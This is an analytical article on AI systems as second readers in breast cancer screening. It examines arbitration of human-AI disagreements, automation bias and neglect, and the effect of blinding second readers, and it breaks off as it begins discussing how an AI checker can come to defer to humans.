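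The published percentages can be reproduced only by dividing the time saved by the time the human arm spent on ordinary readings, excluding arbitration. They also leave out the nearly 9% of women whose images the AI system couldn't handle and who would still need two human readers. Including these women lowers the overall saving to about 31%.

This is still a large saving. Arbitration would cancel it out only if each case took 18 times as long as an ordinary reading at the first centre, or 40 times as long at the second. Many disputes may be quick to settle. De Vries and colleagues report that reviewers in Scotland took 30 seconds or less over three of the eleven extra cancers from AI-only flags. But a programme short of experienced arbitrators could still have trouble, even if it saves many hours of ordinary reading.

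### Whose flags the Stockholm radiologists upheld

In ScreenTrustCAD, a live screening trial in Stockholm, two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 54,991 women. If any of the three flagged a woman, her case went to a consensus discussion. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) counts what happened to the cases with each combination of flags. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's figures.

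| Flagged by | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalled | Cancers per 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22 | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| AI system and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25 | 9.7 |
| Two radiologists only | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34 | 28.3 |

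After discussion, women flagged by one radiologist alone were three times as likely to be recalled as women flagged by the AI system alone. Yet the AI-only flags led to twice as many detected cancers from a third as many recalls. Similarly, women flagged by two radiologists were more likely to be recalled than women flagged by one radiologist and the AI system, but far less likely to have cancer.

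Dembrower and colleagues suggest that radiologists rely differently on a flag from a colleague than on one from an AI system, and that this may hide some of the AI system's benefit. The high predictive value describes only the women who were recalled, so it can't show that the radiologists in the discussion should have recalled many more of the women whom only the AI system had flagged.

Suppose that 20 of the 1,886 women with AI-only flags had cancer. The discussion would have caught 19 of them and missed one, an excellent result. If 60 had cancer, it would still have caught only 19 and missed 41. The predictive value is 22% in both cases because it depends only on the 86 recalls.

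If the arbitrators had been slightly less strict, they would also have recalled the most suspicious of the women they dismissed. Her chance of cancer could be much lower than the average among the women they did recall. If an AI system flags a few clear cancers and a great many obvious false alarms, good arbitrators will recall few women, and many of those will have cancer. If radiologists mostly flag borderline cases, good arbitrators will recall more women and find cancer in fewer of them. The Stockholm figures could therefore come from arbitrators who applied the same standard to both kinds of flag. *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, in Diagnostic Imaging, reports that the researchers acknowledge that subtler signs on the image might explain the low recall rate better than a lack of trust.

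Evidence is missing on what later happened to the 1,800 women in Stockholm whose AI-only flags were dismissed in discussion. In the London study, about 3% of the women on whom arbitrators overruled the AI system had an interval or next-round cancer, compared with 0.8% of all the women in the study. Some of the 1,800 women in Stockholm probably had early cancers too, but the London rate can't be used to estimate reliably how many, because the AI systems and the arbitrators were different.

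The figures are more conclusive for women whom one or both radiologists flagged and the AI system cleared. After discussion, 623 of these women were recalled, and 18 of them had cancer. These 623 women accounted for nearly half of all recalls but only 8% of the cancers found.

The trial's main result, as de Vries and colleagues describe it, was that one radiologist and the AI system found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. Capio S:t Göran, the hospital that took part, announced that the share of breast cancers detected rose almost tenfold as soon as AI was involved. That figure compares predictive values, 25% for the AI system with one radiologist and 2.5% for two radiologists, rather than numbers of cancers found. The hospital now uses AI for every mammogram and says that it finds slightly more cancers and recalls slightly fewer women.

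Some of the additional cancers may also matter less. Of the recalls from AI-only flags, 22% led to a cancer diagnosis, but only 13% led to a diagnosis of invasive cancer. For a lone radiologist's flags, the figure was about 3% on either count. The AI system's rate was still much higher, but a good part of its lead came from ductal carcinoma in situ, which may never spread.

### Why simulated arbitration can mislead

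Most studies of AI second readers use old records, which contain no arbitration decisions for cases that only the AI system would have disputed. The researchers have to invent those decisions, and how they do so can determine the study's result in advance.

Sharma and colleagues kept the original readers' shared decision in these cases, so every new dispute went against the AI system, even when it was right. The Danish study assumed that arbitrators would be as accurate on new disputes as on disputes between people. That is more realistic, but the new cases may be harder, because they include cancers that two radiologists both overlooked and a third may well overlook too.

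*Simulated arbitration of discordance between radiologists and artificial intelligence interpretation* (2024) took another approach, testing many possible arbitrators to see how good they would have to be. It used the 20,120 Western Australian disagreements that had never gone to arbitration. In 1,000 simulations, the researchers assigned each case a random probability of recall, then varied how often the arbitrators recalled women with each kind of outcome.

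If the arbitrators recalled every disputed cancer that the programme had found, they also had to recall 63% of the disputed interval cancers to be at least 95% sure of finding more cancers than the programme had. If they recalled only 80% of the disputed cancers that the programme had found, they needed to recall 91% of the interval cancers for the same certainty. They also had to dismiss at least 93.5% of the disputed healthy women to keep the recall rate from exceeding the programme's actual 3.38%.

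The London arbitrators fell far short of those standards. In the AI arm, they upheld the flags for only 12 of 44 interval cancers (27%) and for about a quarter of the healthy women whom the AI system had flagged. The comparison is rough because the programmes differ in how often they screen and in which cases count as disputed, but it suggests that replacing a reader in Western Australia at that operating point would have risked more recalls without finding more cancers.

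A simulation that assumed perfect arbitrators in London would have put the AI system's gain at 70 additional cancers, when the actual gain was nine. A simulation that used Sharma and colleagues' method would have missed any gain from disputes that the original readers never had. Such simulations are still useful for estimating how many disputes an AI reader would cause, but they are a poor guide to how many of the cancers it flags a programme would find.

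The London study is also an imperfect guide, because only one of its 22 readers had used AI before. The readers learned about the system from a ten-minute video, 100 worked examples and a short pilot. Arbitrators who used it every day and learned which women turned out to have cancer might become better at telling its correct flags from its incorrect ones.

### Proposals for better arbitration

Warren and colleagues mention that a programme could send women straight to recall when the AI system is very confident. This would stop arbitrators from dismissing its strongest flags, but the threshold would have to be extremely strict. In Scotland, de Vries and colleagues calculated that a stricter operating point would have flagged 896 women for review instead of 1,345, while still flagging ten of the eleven extra cancers. Recalling all 896 without review would have almost tripled the programme's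 recall rate, with about 90 recalls for each of those cancers. Reviewers needed only 45 recalls to find all ten.

A strict enough threshold would avoid most of those recalls, but it might mainly flag obvious cancers, which arbitrators would usually recall anyway. The cancers that arbitrators dismissed in London were mostly interval and next-round cancers. Many of these have only faint signs, so they are less likely to get the highest scores.

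Another idea is to hide which reader flagged a case, so that arbitrators judge only the image. Sossavi and colleagues tested something similar by randomly telling or not telling second readers whether the first reader was a radiologist or an AI system. All marks looked the same. Hiding the source reduced the share of the first reader's errors that second readers corrected from 19.1% to 13.6%.

Hiding the source also did little to stop readers from wrongly dismissing cancers. The second readers rejected 13 correct flags from the AI system, seven when they knew the source and six when they didn't. They rejected no correct flags from radiologists in either condition. Distrust of AI can't easily explain the six, unless the readers guessed where the marks came from. Most of the 13 cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries, which suggests that the AI system's correct flags were harder to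 believe. The test included only 220 women and no earlier mammograms, and the readers were not arbitrators, so it can't rule out that hiding the source would help in real screening.

Showing arbitrators the AI system's confidence score is more promising, because the score is informative. In Scotland, one in 90 of the 896 women flagged above the stricter operating point had cancer, compared with only one of the 449 flagged below it. An arbitrator who knew which group a case belonged to could spend more time on the stronger flags. However, none of these studies tested whether arbitrators decide better when they see a score, and a low score might lead them to dismiss a faint cancer they would otherwise have examined properly.

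Arbitrators would also need to know what a score means. Diagnostic Imaging describes a 55-year-old woman in the Stockholm trial whom neither radiologist had flagged. The AI system gave her mammogram a score of 73, and she turned out to have a 9 mm invasive cancer that had spread to a lymph node. A score of 73 does not mean a 73% chance of cancer, so an arbitrator would need to know how many women with similar scores had cancer after a radiologist had cleared them.

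Warren and colleagues also propose that the AI system name the type of abnormality. This might help arbitrators dismiss false alarms more than it helps them find cancers. Sossavi and colleagues found that readers corrected 63% of the AI system's false alarms for large calcium deposits, but only 21% of those for benign masses.

Programmes could also change what they ask arbitrators to do. De Vries and colleagues told their Scottish reviewers to recall women with subtle changes as well as those with clearly suspicious findings. The reviewers still recalled about the same small share of women (4.1%) as were recalled in Stockholm after discussion of AI-only flags (4.6%). If the instruction made the Scottish reviewers more willing to recall women, the effect was too small to stand out in this comparison.

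An AI system can also advise the arbitrator on cases that people have flagged. Kerschke and colleagues tested this on the records of 2,257 German women whom a consensus conference had recalled. They ran the Transpara system on the suspicious spots and calculated what would have happened if the conference had dismissed every spot that the system didn't score. About 600 women would have avoided a false alarm, 30% of those who had one. But the conference would also have dismissed 17 of the 295 cancers it had correctly recalled.

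That is about 35 healthy women spared for each cancer missed. In the Stockholm trial, dismissing every woman the AI system had cleared would have spared 605 healthy women and missed 18 cancers, or 34 to one. The ratios are similar even though the two studies used different AI systems in different countries. The trade-off looked better for masses in the German study, where the AI system's sensitivity was 97.1%, compared with 98.5% for the human readers.

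An arbitrator given the score as advice could do better or worse than this fixed rule. Kerschke and colleagues did not show the scores to arbitrators, and their records included only women whom the conference had recalled. The study therefore can't show whether AI advice would help arbitrators recall a woman with cancer whom they would otherwise dismiss.

ISRCTN's *A prospective study to assess the impact and benefits* (2023) describes a trial in Leeds set up to measure how an AI system's opinion affects live decisions. Two people read every mammogram without seeing the AI system's opinion. For a random half of the women, the arbitrators then saw that opinion alongside the two readers' opinions. The planned total was about 6,900 women, of whom 60 or 70 would probably have cancer. That may be enough to show whether the AI system's opinion sways arbitrators, the trial's main question, but it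 is too few to show reliably whether they find more cancers as a result.

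## When people give way to a wrong checker, or ignore a right one

Arbitrators in London and Stockholm overruled most of the flags raised only by an AI system, including some for women who had cancer. In other experiments, radiologists have missed cancers that a computer had failed to mark, apparently because the lack of a mark reassured them. People who see an AI system's assessment may trust it too little or too much, and the disagreement rate alone can't show which.

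### How to tell bias from justified reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated judgement that is wrong. Automation neglect is the tendency to give an automated judgement less weight than its accuracy deserves. Justified reliance means giving a judgement the weight its accuracy deserves, which will still lead to some mistakes because no AI system is always right.

Suppose a radiologist and an AI system disagree about 100 cases, the AI is right about 70 of them, and every mistake is equally serious. The radiologist gets 30 cases right if she never gives way and 70 if she always does. Now suppose she gives way in 80% of the cases where the AI is right and 40% of those where it is wrong. She gets 74 right. She accepts 12 wrong judgements but still does better than if she had always ignored the AI or always followed it.

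To judge how well a radiologist uses the AI, researchers need to know what she would have decided alone, what the AI's output was and whether the patient had the disease. They can then count how often she gives up a right answer and how often she keeps a wrong one. Some studies ask for a provisional answer before showing the AI's. Others have the same person read the same cases with and without AI, weeks apart. Without such a comparison, researchers can't tell whether a radiologist who misses a cancer that the AI also missed deferred to the AI or found the cancer hard to see.

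In screening, a missed cancer does much more harm than an unnecessary recall. Fewer than one in five of the women British programmes recall turn out to have cancer. A radiologist can therefore be dismissing too many AI flags even if most of those she dismisses are false alarms.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists gave their reasons for changing their minds in response to an AI. They changed their assessment about as often because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked as because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust. A trainee who looks at the image again is using the AI as a checker, while one who merely feels reassured may be showing automation bias. These are the trainees' own explanations, though, and people don't always know why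 they changed their minds.

### The first generation of mammography software

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which American regulators approved for mammography in 1998, marked areas of the image for radiologists to check. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, cite an estimate that one leading system marked about 90% of cancers. It also put an average of 2.06 marks, or prompts, on each case. At that rate, screening 1,000 women would produce about 2,060 prompts, although only about eight of the women would have cancer. Even with two correct prompts for every cancer, more than 99% of the prompts would be false.

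Alberdi and colleagues studied what happened when a prompt was missing, whereas the main worry had been that so many false prompts would lower radiologists' accuracy. They gave 20 British film readers 60 cases, including 30 cancers, and chose the cases so that for 20 of those cancers the software had marked either nothing or only the wrong place. The readers knew the software from an earlier trial, in which it had missed only about 30% of cancers. The researchers made the new cases look as similar as possible to the earlier ones, so that the readers wouldn't notice that the software was missing far more cancers.

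The readers recalled only 52% of the cancers on average. The cases might just have been difficult, so the researchers showed them to 19 other readers without prompts, who did significantly better. The difference was largest for the cancers that the software had failed to mark. The instructions had told the first group to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the prompts, but some of those readers seem to have taken a missing prompt as evidence that the woman was healthy.

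The experiment has one important weakness. The researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they couldn't assign readers to the groups at random. The two groups had similar experience and qualifications, but the second may still have been better at finding cancer.

CAD was a disappointment in ordinary practice. In one comparison of 43 American mammography facilities, seven introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002. Their radiologists had recalled 101 women per 1,000 mammograms before CAD and recalled 132 with it, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. The number of cancers found hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could easily be chance, since only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer.

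These figures suggest that radiologists dismissed most of the false prompts but still accepted too many. In the British test sets, the same brand of software marked between 59% and 77% of the normal cases. If it marked a similar share in America, radiologists must have dismissed its prompts for most healthy women, because recalls rose by only about 31 per 1,000 mammograms. The prompts they accepted led to those extra recalls, with no clear gain in cancers found.

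### What radiologists do when the AI is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They rated each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They were also shown a rating that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

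| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was correct | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones but still got most of those cases wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that made a mammogram seem more suspicious than it was.

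The published summary doesn't report how accurately the radiologists read the same mammograms without suggestions, so the drop of 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists isn't a direct measure of the harm. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a wrong decision about recall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI system was simulated.

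Some of the trust was also reasonable, because someone who has checked ten suggestions and found them all correct has good grounds to expect that the next will probably be correct too. The experiment created that expectation and then made 30% of the later suggestions wrong. It shows that a good first impression can badly mislead radiologists, but it can't show how far they would follow a real system whose errors they had come to know.

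*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer British experiment that used a real AI system. Ten screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then again with it six weeks later. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On these cases, an eye tracker recorded 0.47 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second without AI and 0.44 with it. The difference is only about one fixation every 30 seconds, so less searching may not explain the whole drop in sensitivity.

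Surprisingly, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% for the 14 healthy women whose mammograms the AI had wrongly marked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these cases. Six of the ten readers would have recalled the woman when they read without AI, but only two would have after seeing three AI marks, which had scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. A low score may have reassured readers about something that already worried them, even though the researchers counted the mark as a false positive.

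The experiment was small, and every reader did the unaided reading first. The AI had also missed 14 of the 40 cancers, many more than the readers would have expected. Results were more favourable in RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*, in which 12 radiologists read 150 examinations. With AI, they distinguished cancers from healthy cases more accurately and spent more time looking at the areas that contained a lesion.

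All of these experiments showed people the AI's output while they were still reading the mammogram. An AI second reader can't influence the first reader this way if its result stays hidden until she has decided. The risk is then that the arbitrator, reassured because the AI flagged nothing, will dismiss a cancer that a radiologist has flagged.

### Evidence of neglect

Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite problem in an experiment with 227 radiologists, who gave too little weight to the AI's advice when they examined chest X-rays. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, call this automation neglect. The experiment recorded how likely the radiologists thought a disease was, so we can compare how much the AI's advice changed their estimates with how much it should have.

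Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 10% chance of having a disease, which is odds of 1 to 9, and the AI then flags the case. If such a flag is nine times as common in patients with the disease as in similar patients without it, the radiologist should multiply the odds by nine, which gives 9 to 9, or a 50% chance. A radiologist who moves only to 25%, which is odds of 3 to 9, has treated the flag as if it were only three times as common in patients with the disease.

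"Similar patients" here means patients whose images look the same to the radiologist. If the AI is reacting to a shadow she has already considered, its flag gives her little new information and should barely change her judgment. How much weight she should give the AI therefore depends partly on how correlated their errors are. A researcher who looked only at the AI's accuracy could conclude that she was neglecting its advice when she was right to be cautious.

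Agarwal's result doesn't contradict the mammography experiments. A radiologist could give an AI half the weight it deserves in every case and still repeat its mistakes when her own opinion was weak. The tasks also differed, and it is probably easier to adopt a suggested category than to work out how far a flag should change a probability.

The experiment by Sossavi and colleagues also tests whether people treat an AI's opinion differently from a colleague's. Four second readers in Strasbourg each read every case, and whether they were checking an AI system or a radiologist was decided at random.

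After adjustment for whether the first reader was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first as when a human had (the odds ratio is 2.05 in the paper's summary and 2.14 in its results). Doubling the odds less than doubles the probability, so if second readers corrected a third of human errors, they would correct half of the AI's.

Most of this advantage came from AI false alarms, which the second readers may have found easier to recognise, especially when the AI had marked large, harmless calcium deposits. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of the readers' attitude to AI from the effect of the kind of mistake that AI makes.

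The random disclosure is a better test of attitude. Second readers corrected more errors when they knew who had read first (19.1%, compared with 13.6%). These appear to be shares of all readings, including those with no error to correct, so they don't show what proportion of errors was corrected. The researchers had given the second readers a summary of the AI's accuracy and common failures, and knowing which readings came from the AI would have helped them use it. The higher correction rate therefore looks more like justified reliance than prejudice. But the only correct flags they rejected came from the AI, so they may have been too sceptical of it about some cancers.

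### Why a test full of cancers changes the readers

Of the 220 women in Strasbourg, 85 (39%) had cancer, compared with less than 1% in ordinary screening. Sossavi and colleagues adjusted their results to a prevalence of 0.6% and estimated recall rates of 16.8% when a radiologist read first and 20.8% when the AI did. The recall rate in British double reading is 4.4%. The adjustment corrects for the high proportion of cancers, but not for its effect on how the readers behaved.

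*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* shows how large that change in behaviour can be. It used Swedish mammograms from 379 women with cancer and 379 without. In ordinary screening, radiologists had read these images with a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 98%. Other radiologists then read them as a set, without knowing that half of the women had cancer, and had a sensitivity of 81% but a specificity of only 67%. The lack of earlier images for comparison may explain some of their false alarms, but they had probably also noticed how common cancer was and become quicker to flag images.

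Six weeks later, they read the set again with AI. Sensitivity fell to 75% and specificity rose to 86%. The two readers of each case dropped a total of 168 flags, 57 of them for women with cancer, and added only six. After the consensus discussions, they had missed 39 cancers that they caught without AI and found 16 that they had missed before, while false recalls had fallen from 124 to 53.

The AI's threshold came from ordinary screening, where it matched the specificity of an average radiologist, and the AI pulled the readers back towards their normal working habits. The cancers they gave up count as automation bias if judged by sensitivity alone, but the readers might never have flagged some of them in ordinary work. An experiment with many cancers can't measure how often people would wrongly give way in a screening programme, though it can show that an AI's opinion sways them. Random comparisons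 within such an experiment, such as the disclosure test in Strasbourg, also remain fair.

### Why radiologists rejected fewer flags for lung clots

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied radiologists' real decisions over several years on 117,063 CT scans of patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. An American hospital system introduced AI for these scans between 2019 and 2022, and a little over half of the scans came after its introduction. When the AI detected a clot, the radiologist saw an alert and a picture of the suspicious area.

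In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results. By the second year, they rejected 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed with it in 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

The fall could mean that radiologists learned to trust a good system, or that they stopped checking a flawed one. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 AI flags in each year to show how either explanation could produce the same rates.

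| | Learning | Growing automation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 880 | 700 |
| False flags | 120 | 300 |
| Rejected in year one | 180 correct, 120 false | 300 false |
| Rejected in year two | 120 false | 120 false |

If the first explanation is right, radiologists in the second year accepted 180 real clots that they would previously have missed. If the second is right, they accepted 180 false alarms that they would previously have caught, and patients may have taken blood thinners they didn't need. Both could be partly true. The alert also became better integrated with the radiologists' software, and hospitals that feared lawsuits may have encouraged them to agree with it.

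Other figures in the study don't show which explanation is right. Either explanation would raise the share of scans diagnosed with a clot by about two percentage points between the first and second years, but that share already varied between 7% and 14% from month to month. Death rates were roughly unchanged after the AI arrived, but many things besides a radiologist's response to an alert affect whether a patient dies.

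Follow-up scans give a little evidence about whether the rejected AI flags were correct. Only 26 patients had another scan within 30 days of a rejected flag. On that scan, the AI and the radiologist agreed that 8 patients (31%) had a clot and 17 (65%) had none. Doctors chose whom to scan again, so these patients may not be typical, and a new clot could have formed between scans.

Independent experts could separate learning from bias by re-reading a random sample of accepted and rejected flags from both years, without seeing the AI's output or the original decision. If radiologists had learned, the second year's accepted flags would include more real clots that they would once have rejected, whereas bias would lead them to accept more false alarms. The hospitals could also hide the alert for a random sample of scans until the radiologist had recorded an opinion. That would show what radiologists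 still notice on their own, and how often the alert changes a right answer to a wrong one.

Radiologists with the same rejection rate may behave quite differently. Those who looked at the AI's picture for 8% of alerts rejected about 19% of its flags, as did those who looked at it for 45%. Those who looked at it for 26% rejected only 9%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group bypassed the AI and the second examined its evidence critically. That is plausible, but they could not tell which group was right more often.

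### Who should answer first

If people anchor on an AI's opinion, an obvious remedy is to make them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, wants trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI's, and calls this the easiest protection available.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the idea with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start. The other eight gave provisional answers first, then saw the AI's and could change their own.

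When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its answers at once agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who gave a provisional answer first. The AI had less influence on findings that could threaten the animal's life. Asking for a provisional answer didn't noticeably slow the work.

The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers. That was about 5% of the answers on which they had initially disagreed with the AI, even though the AI was more accurate than they were (94% against 90%). On the findings with the most reliable correct answers, the radiologists who answered first did better when the AI was wrong (66% correct, against 62%) and worse when it was right (94%, against 96%). Answering first seems to have made them less likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

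The differences are small and the study had few participants, but the result suggests that a first reader who is asked to reconsider every case on which the AI disagrees may defend her original answer. Radiologists in the German safety net also committed to an answer first, but they accepted just under half of the alerts. Those alerts appeared only when the AI was highly suspicious, whereas the veterinary radiologists had to compare 33 answers for every image. A programme could also send disagreements to arbitration, where somebody with no earlier answer to defend makes the decision.

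### How much giving way would cost

A programme can estimate in advance how much harm automation bias might do. In *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* (2024), Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues used the records of 149,105 Australian screening visits to simulate several ways of adding AI. They then changed up to half of the human decisions that differed from the AI's to match the AI's. In one version, people gave way only when the AI was right, in another only when it was wrong, and in a third, which is their model of automation bias, whether it was right or wrong.

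When the AI replaced the second reader, only the arbitrator could see its opinion. If arbitrators never gave way to the AI, sensitivity was 82.3%, compared with 79.8% for ordinary double reading, and specificity was also slightly higher. Arbitrators would have had to give way in about 30% of their disagreements with the AI before sensitivity fell below that of ordinary double reading, whether they gave way regardless of who was right or only when the AI was wrong.

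That margin is probably too generous. The simulated arbitrators were as good as the programme's real ones, who had recalled 97.5% of the women with cancer in the disputes they settled. That figure overstates their accuracy, because a cancer they dismissed counted against them only if it came to light before the next screen. The London arbitrators dismissed most of the interval cancers they reviewed. The simulation also reversed decisions at random, whereas the Swedish readers mostly gave way on doubtful cases and rarely on those they had rated as clearly suspicious.

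The results of other designs depended more on how people responded. In the triage design, all the human readers could see the AI's opinion. Sensitivity fell to about 73% if they gave way on half of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, and rose to about 83% if they gave way on half of the cases where the AI was right.

Automation bias improved the results for a single reader with AI support. The AI was more sensitive than the average radiologist (75% against 67%) and about as specific, so a radiologist who gave way more often became more accurate. In double reading with arbitration, giving way to the AI removes the independent judgement that makes the second person worth having.

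### How the disagreement rate may change the people

How often an AI system objects may affect how people treat its objections. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year. At the German safety net's rate, she would get about 45 alerts, and four would lead to a cancer diagnosis. At the Hungarian added reader's rate in live use, she would have about 370 flags to review, and three or four would lead to a diagnosis. The two systems would give her about the same number of chances to catch a cancer, but with the Hungarian reader she would review more than 100 unhelpful flags for each useful one.

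The German radiologists accepted alerts far more often than the Hungarian reviewers upheld flags, which fits the idea that people learn to dismiss objections when many are false. But each Hungarian flag was also less likely to be right, so sensible reviewers would have dismissed more of them even on the first day.

The timing of feedback could make dismissal a habit. A radiologist who upholds a false flag may learn within weeks that the patient was healthy, but if she dismisses a correct one, she may not learn about the cancer for years, if ever. The AI would then seem less reliable to her than it is. This is conjecture, since none of these studies measured what radiologists learned from the flags they dismissed.

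Rare objections could cause a different problem. A radiologist who gets 45 alerts a year has few chances to learn what a correct one looks like. The AI raises no alert on the other 4,955 mammograms and is nearly always right, so she may come to rely on it and search less carefully. Experiments by Taib, Alberdi and their colleagues show that people miss more cancers when an AI or CAD system has missed them too. They were too short to show whether the effect grows after months of correct results, or whether people lose skill.

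In laboratory searches, people tend to miss targets that seldom appear. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, accurate computer prompts reduce this problem, but inaccurate ones make people miss more targets. How much people rely on the prompts also depends on what researchers tell them about the prompts, so training might prevent some of the harm.

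In the pulmonary embolism study, the radiologists who disagreed most with the AI rejected about 65% of its positive results in the first year. The figure for the most sceptical group fell to 30% by the second year and rose to about 50% by the fifth. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists deferred too much at first and later judged more independently. But the most sceptical radiologists were not necessarily the same people from year to year, so the pattern doesn't show that any individual became more deferential and then less so.

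A direct test would randomly assign radiologists to use the AI at a strict or a loose operating point for several months. They would all then read the same cases, including the same known AI errors. If frequent false flags lead radiologists to dismiss the AI, the loose-setting group should reject more of the correct flags. If rare flags lead them to trust it too much, the strict-setting group should miss more of the cancers the AI doesn't flag.

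## When the checker gives way to the human

Radiologists and AI systems can sway each other's opinions. A second reader catches a mistake only by disagreeing with the first reader, so one who knows the first reader's answer and shifts towards it will catch fewer mistakes. Some AI systems do this far more readily than people do.

### Second readers who can see the first answer

Between 2009 and 2011, screening units in the south of the Netherlands alternated between months in which the second reader could see the first reader's decision and months in which the second reading was blinded. The programme recalled every woman about whom the readers disagreed. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* found no other study that directly compared the two methods in a breast screening programme.

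| | Blinded | Not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 44,491 | 42,996 |
| Disagreement rate (approximate) | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Recall rate | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 76% |

Blinding more than doubled the disagreement rate. For every 1,000 women, it led to 4.4 more recalls and 0.9 more cancers found, or about five extra recalls for each extra cancer. The difference in cancers found could be due to chance, but the difference in sensitivity, which also counts interval cancers, probably isn't.

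When Dutch second readers could see the first reader's decision, recalls fell by about 5 per 1,000 women and disagreements fell by about 11. If a second reader copied a flag, the programme would have recalled the woman anyway, so only copying a clearance could prevent a recall. Roughly half of the lost disagreements were therefore probably flags that second readers would have raised if they hadn't known that the first reader had cleared the woman.

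A third radiologist later arbitrated the disputed cases as an experiment. With arbitration, sensitivity would have been 76% for blinded and 73% for non-blinded reading, with almost equal recall rates. Arbitration would therefore have removed much of the benefit of blinding. The region kept recalling disputed cases, and by 2013 its radiologists were reading every mammogram blinded, according to *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*.

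English programmes do use arbitration, and there the effect was smaller. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* covers 1,119,191 women, about a third of whom had a blinded second reader. The readers disagreed on 3.57% of cases with blinding and 3.37% without it. Nearly all the difference came from women the first reader had flagged for recall. Blinded second readers cleared 38.6% of them, and unblinded ones cleared 33.0%. First readers flagged about 53 women in every 1,000, so second readers who could see the flag confirmed about three more recalls per 1,000 women screened.

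The extra agreement did not make English screening more accurate. Sensitivity was 82.4% with blinding and 82.6% without it, and blinding slightly lowered the recall rate, from 4.16% to 3.96%. Some of that reduction may come from differences between centres, since first readers, who had no earlier decision to copy, also flagged fewer women when the second reader was blinded.

Seniority affects how much second readers give way. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* examined 81 pairs of readers in Scotland, where second readers could look up the first opinion. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves. If two people read independently, how often they agree shouldn't depend on who reads first, but for four of the ten readers the researchers could test, agreement with the same partners did depend on the order. Pairs that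 agreed more often did not find more or fewer cancers, but the study left out interval cancers, so its results don't include cancers that both readers missed.

Forensic laboratories have the same problem when a second examiner checks whether two bullets came from the same gun. In *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, a field study of real casework, the odds of disagreement were about five times as high when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. If examiners disagreed in 5% of cases when they knew the first conclusion, they would disagree in about 21% when they did not. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* adds that the effect was stronger when the first examiner had a higher professional status. It also describes an examiner who wrongly matched two items in a proficiency test. A colleague who knew his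 conclusion had checked it and agreed without discussion.

None of these studies recorded why people agreed. Some may have wanted to avoid an argument, and others may have thought the first reader more likely to be right. Experiments described in *Experiences of pressure to conform in postgraduate medical education* suggest that people can conform without an argument. In one, most of the medical trainees put a needle into the wrong part of a model knee after seeing needle holes there.

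Trusting an experienced colleague can be sensible for someone deciding alone, but it is less useful in a second reader because the programme already has the first reader's opinion. A second reader who repeats that opinion may become more accurate herself while adding less to the pair's joint decision.

### How an AI system can come to defer

Three things can lead an AI system to defer to the people it checks. The most direct is having the human's answer in its input. For example, a hospital might ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to check a doctor's reasoning using notes that include the suspected diagnosis.

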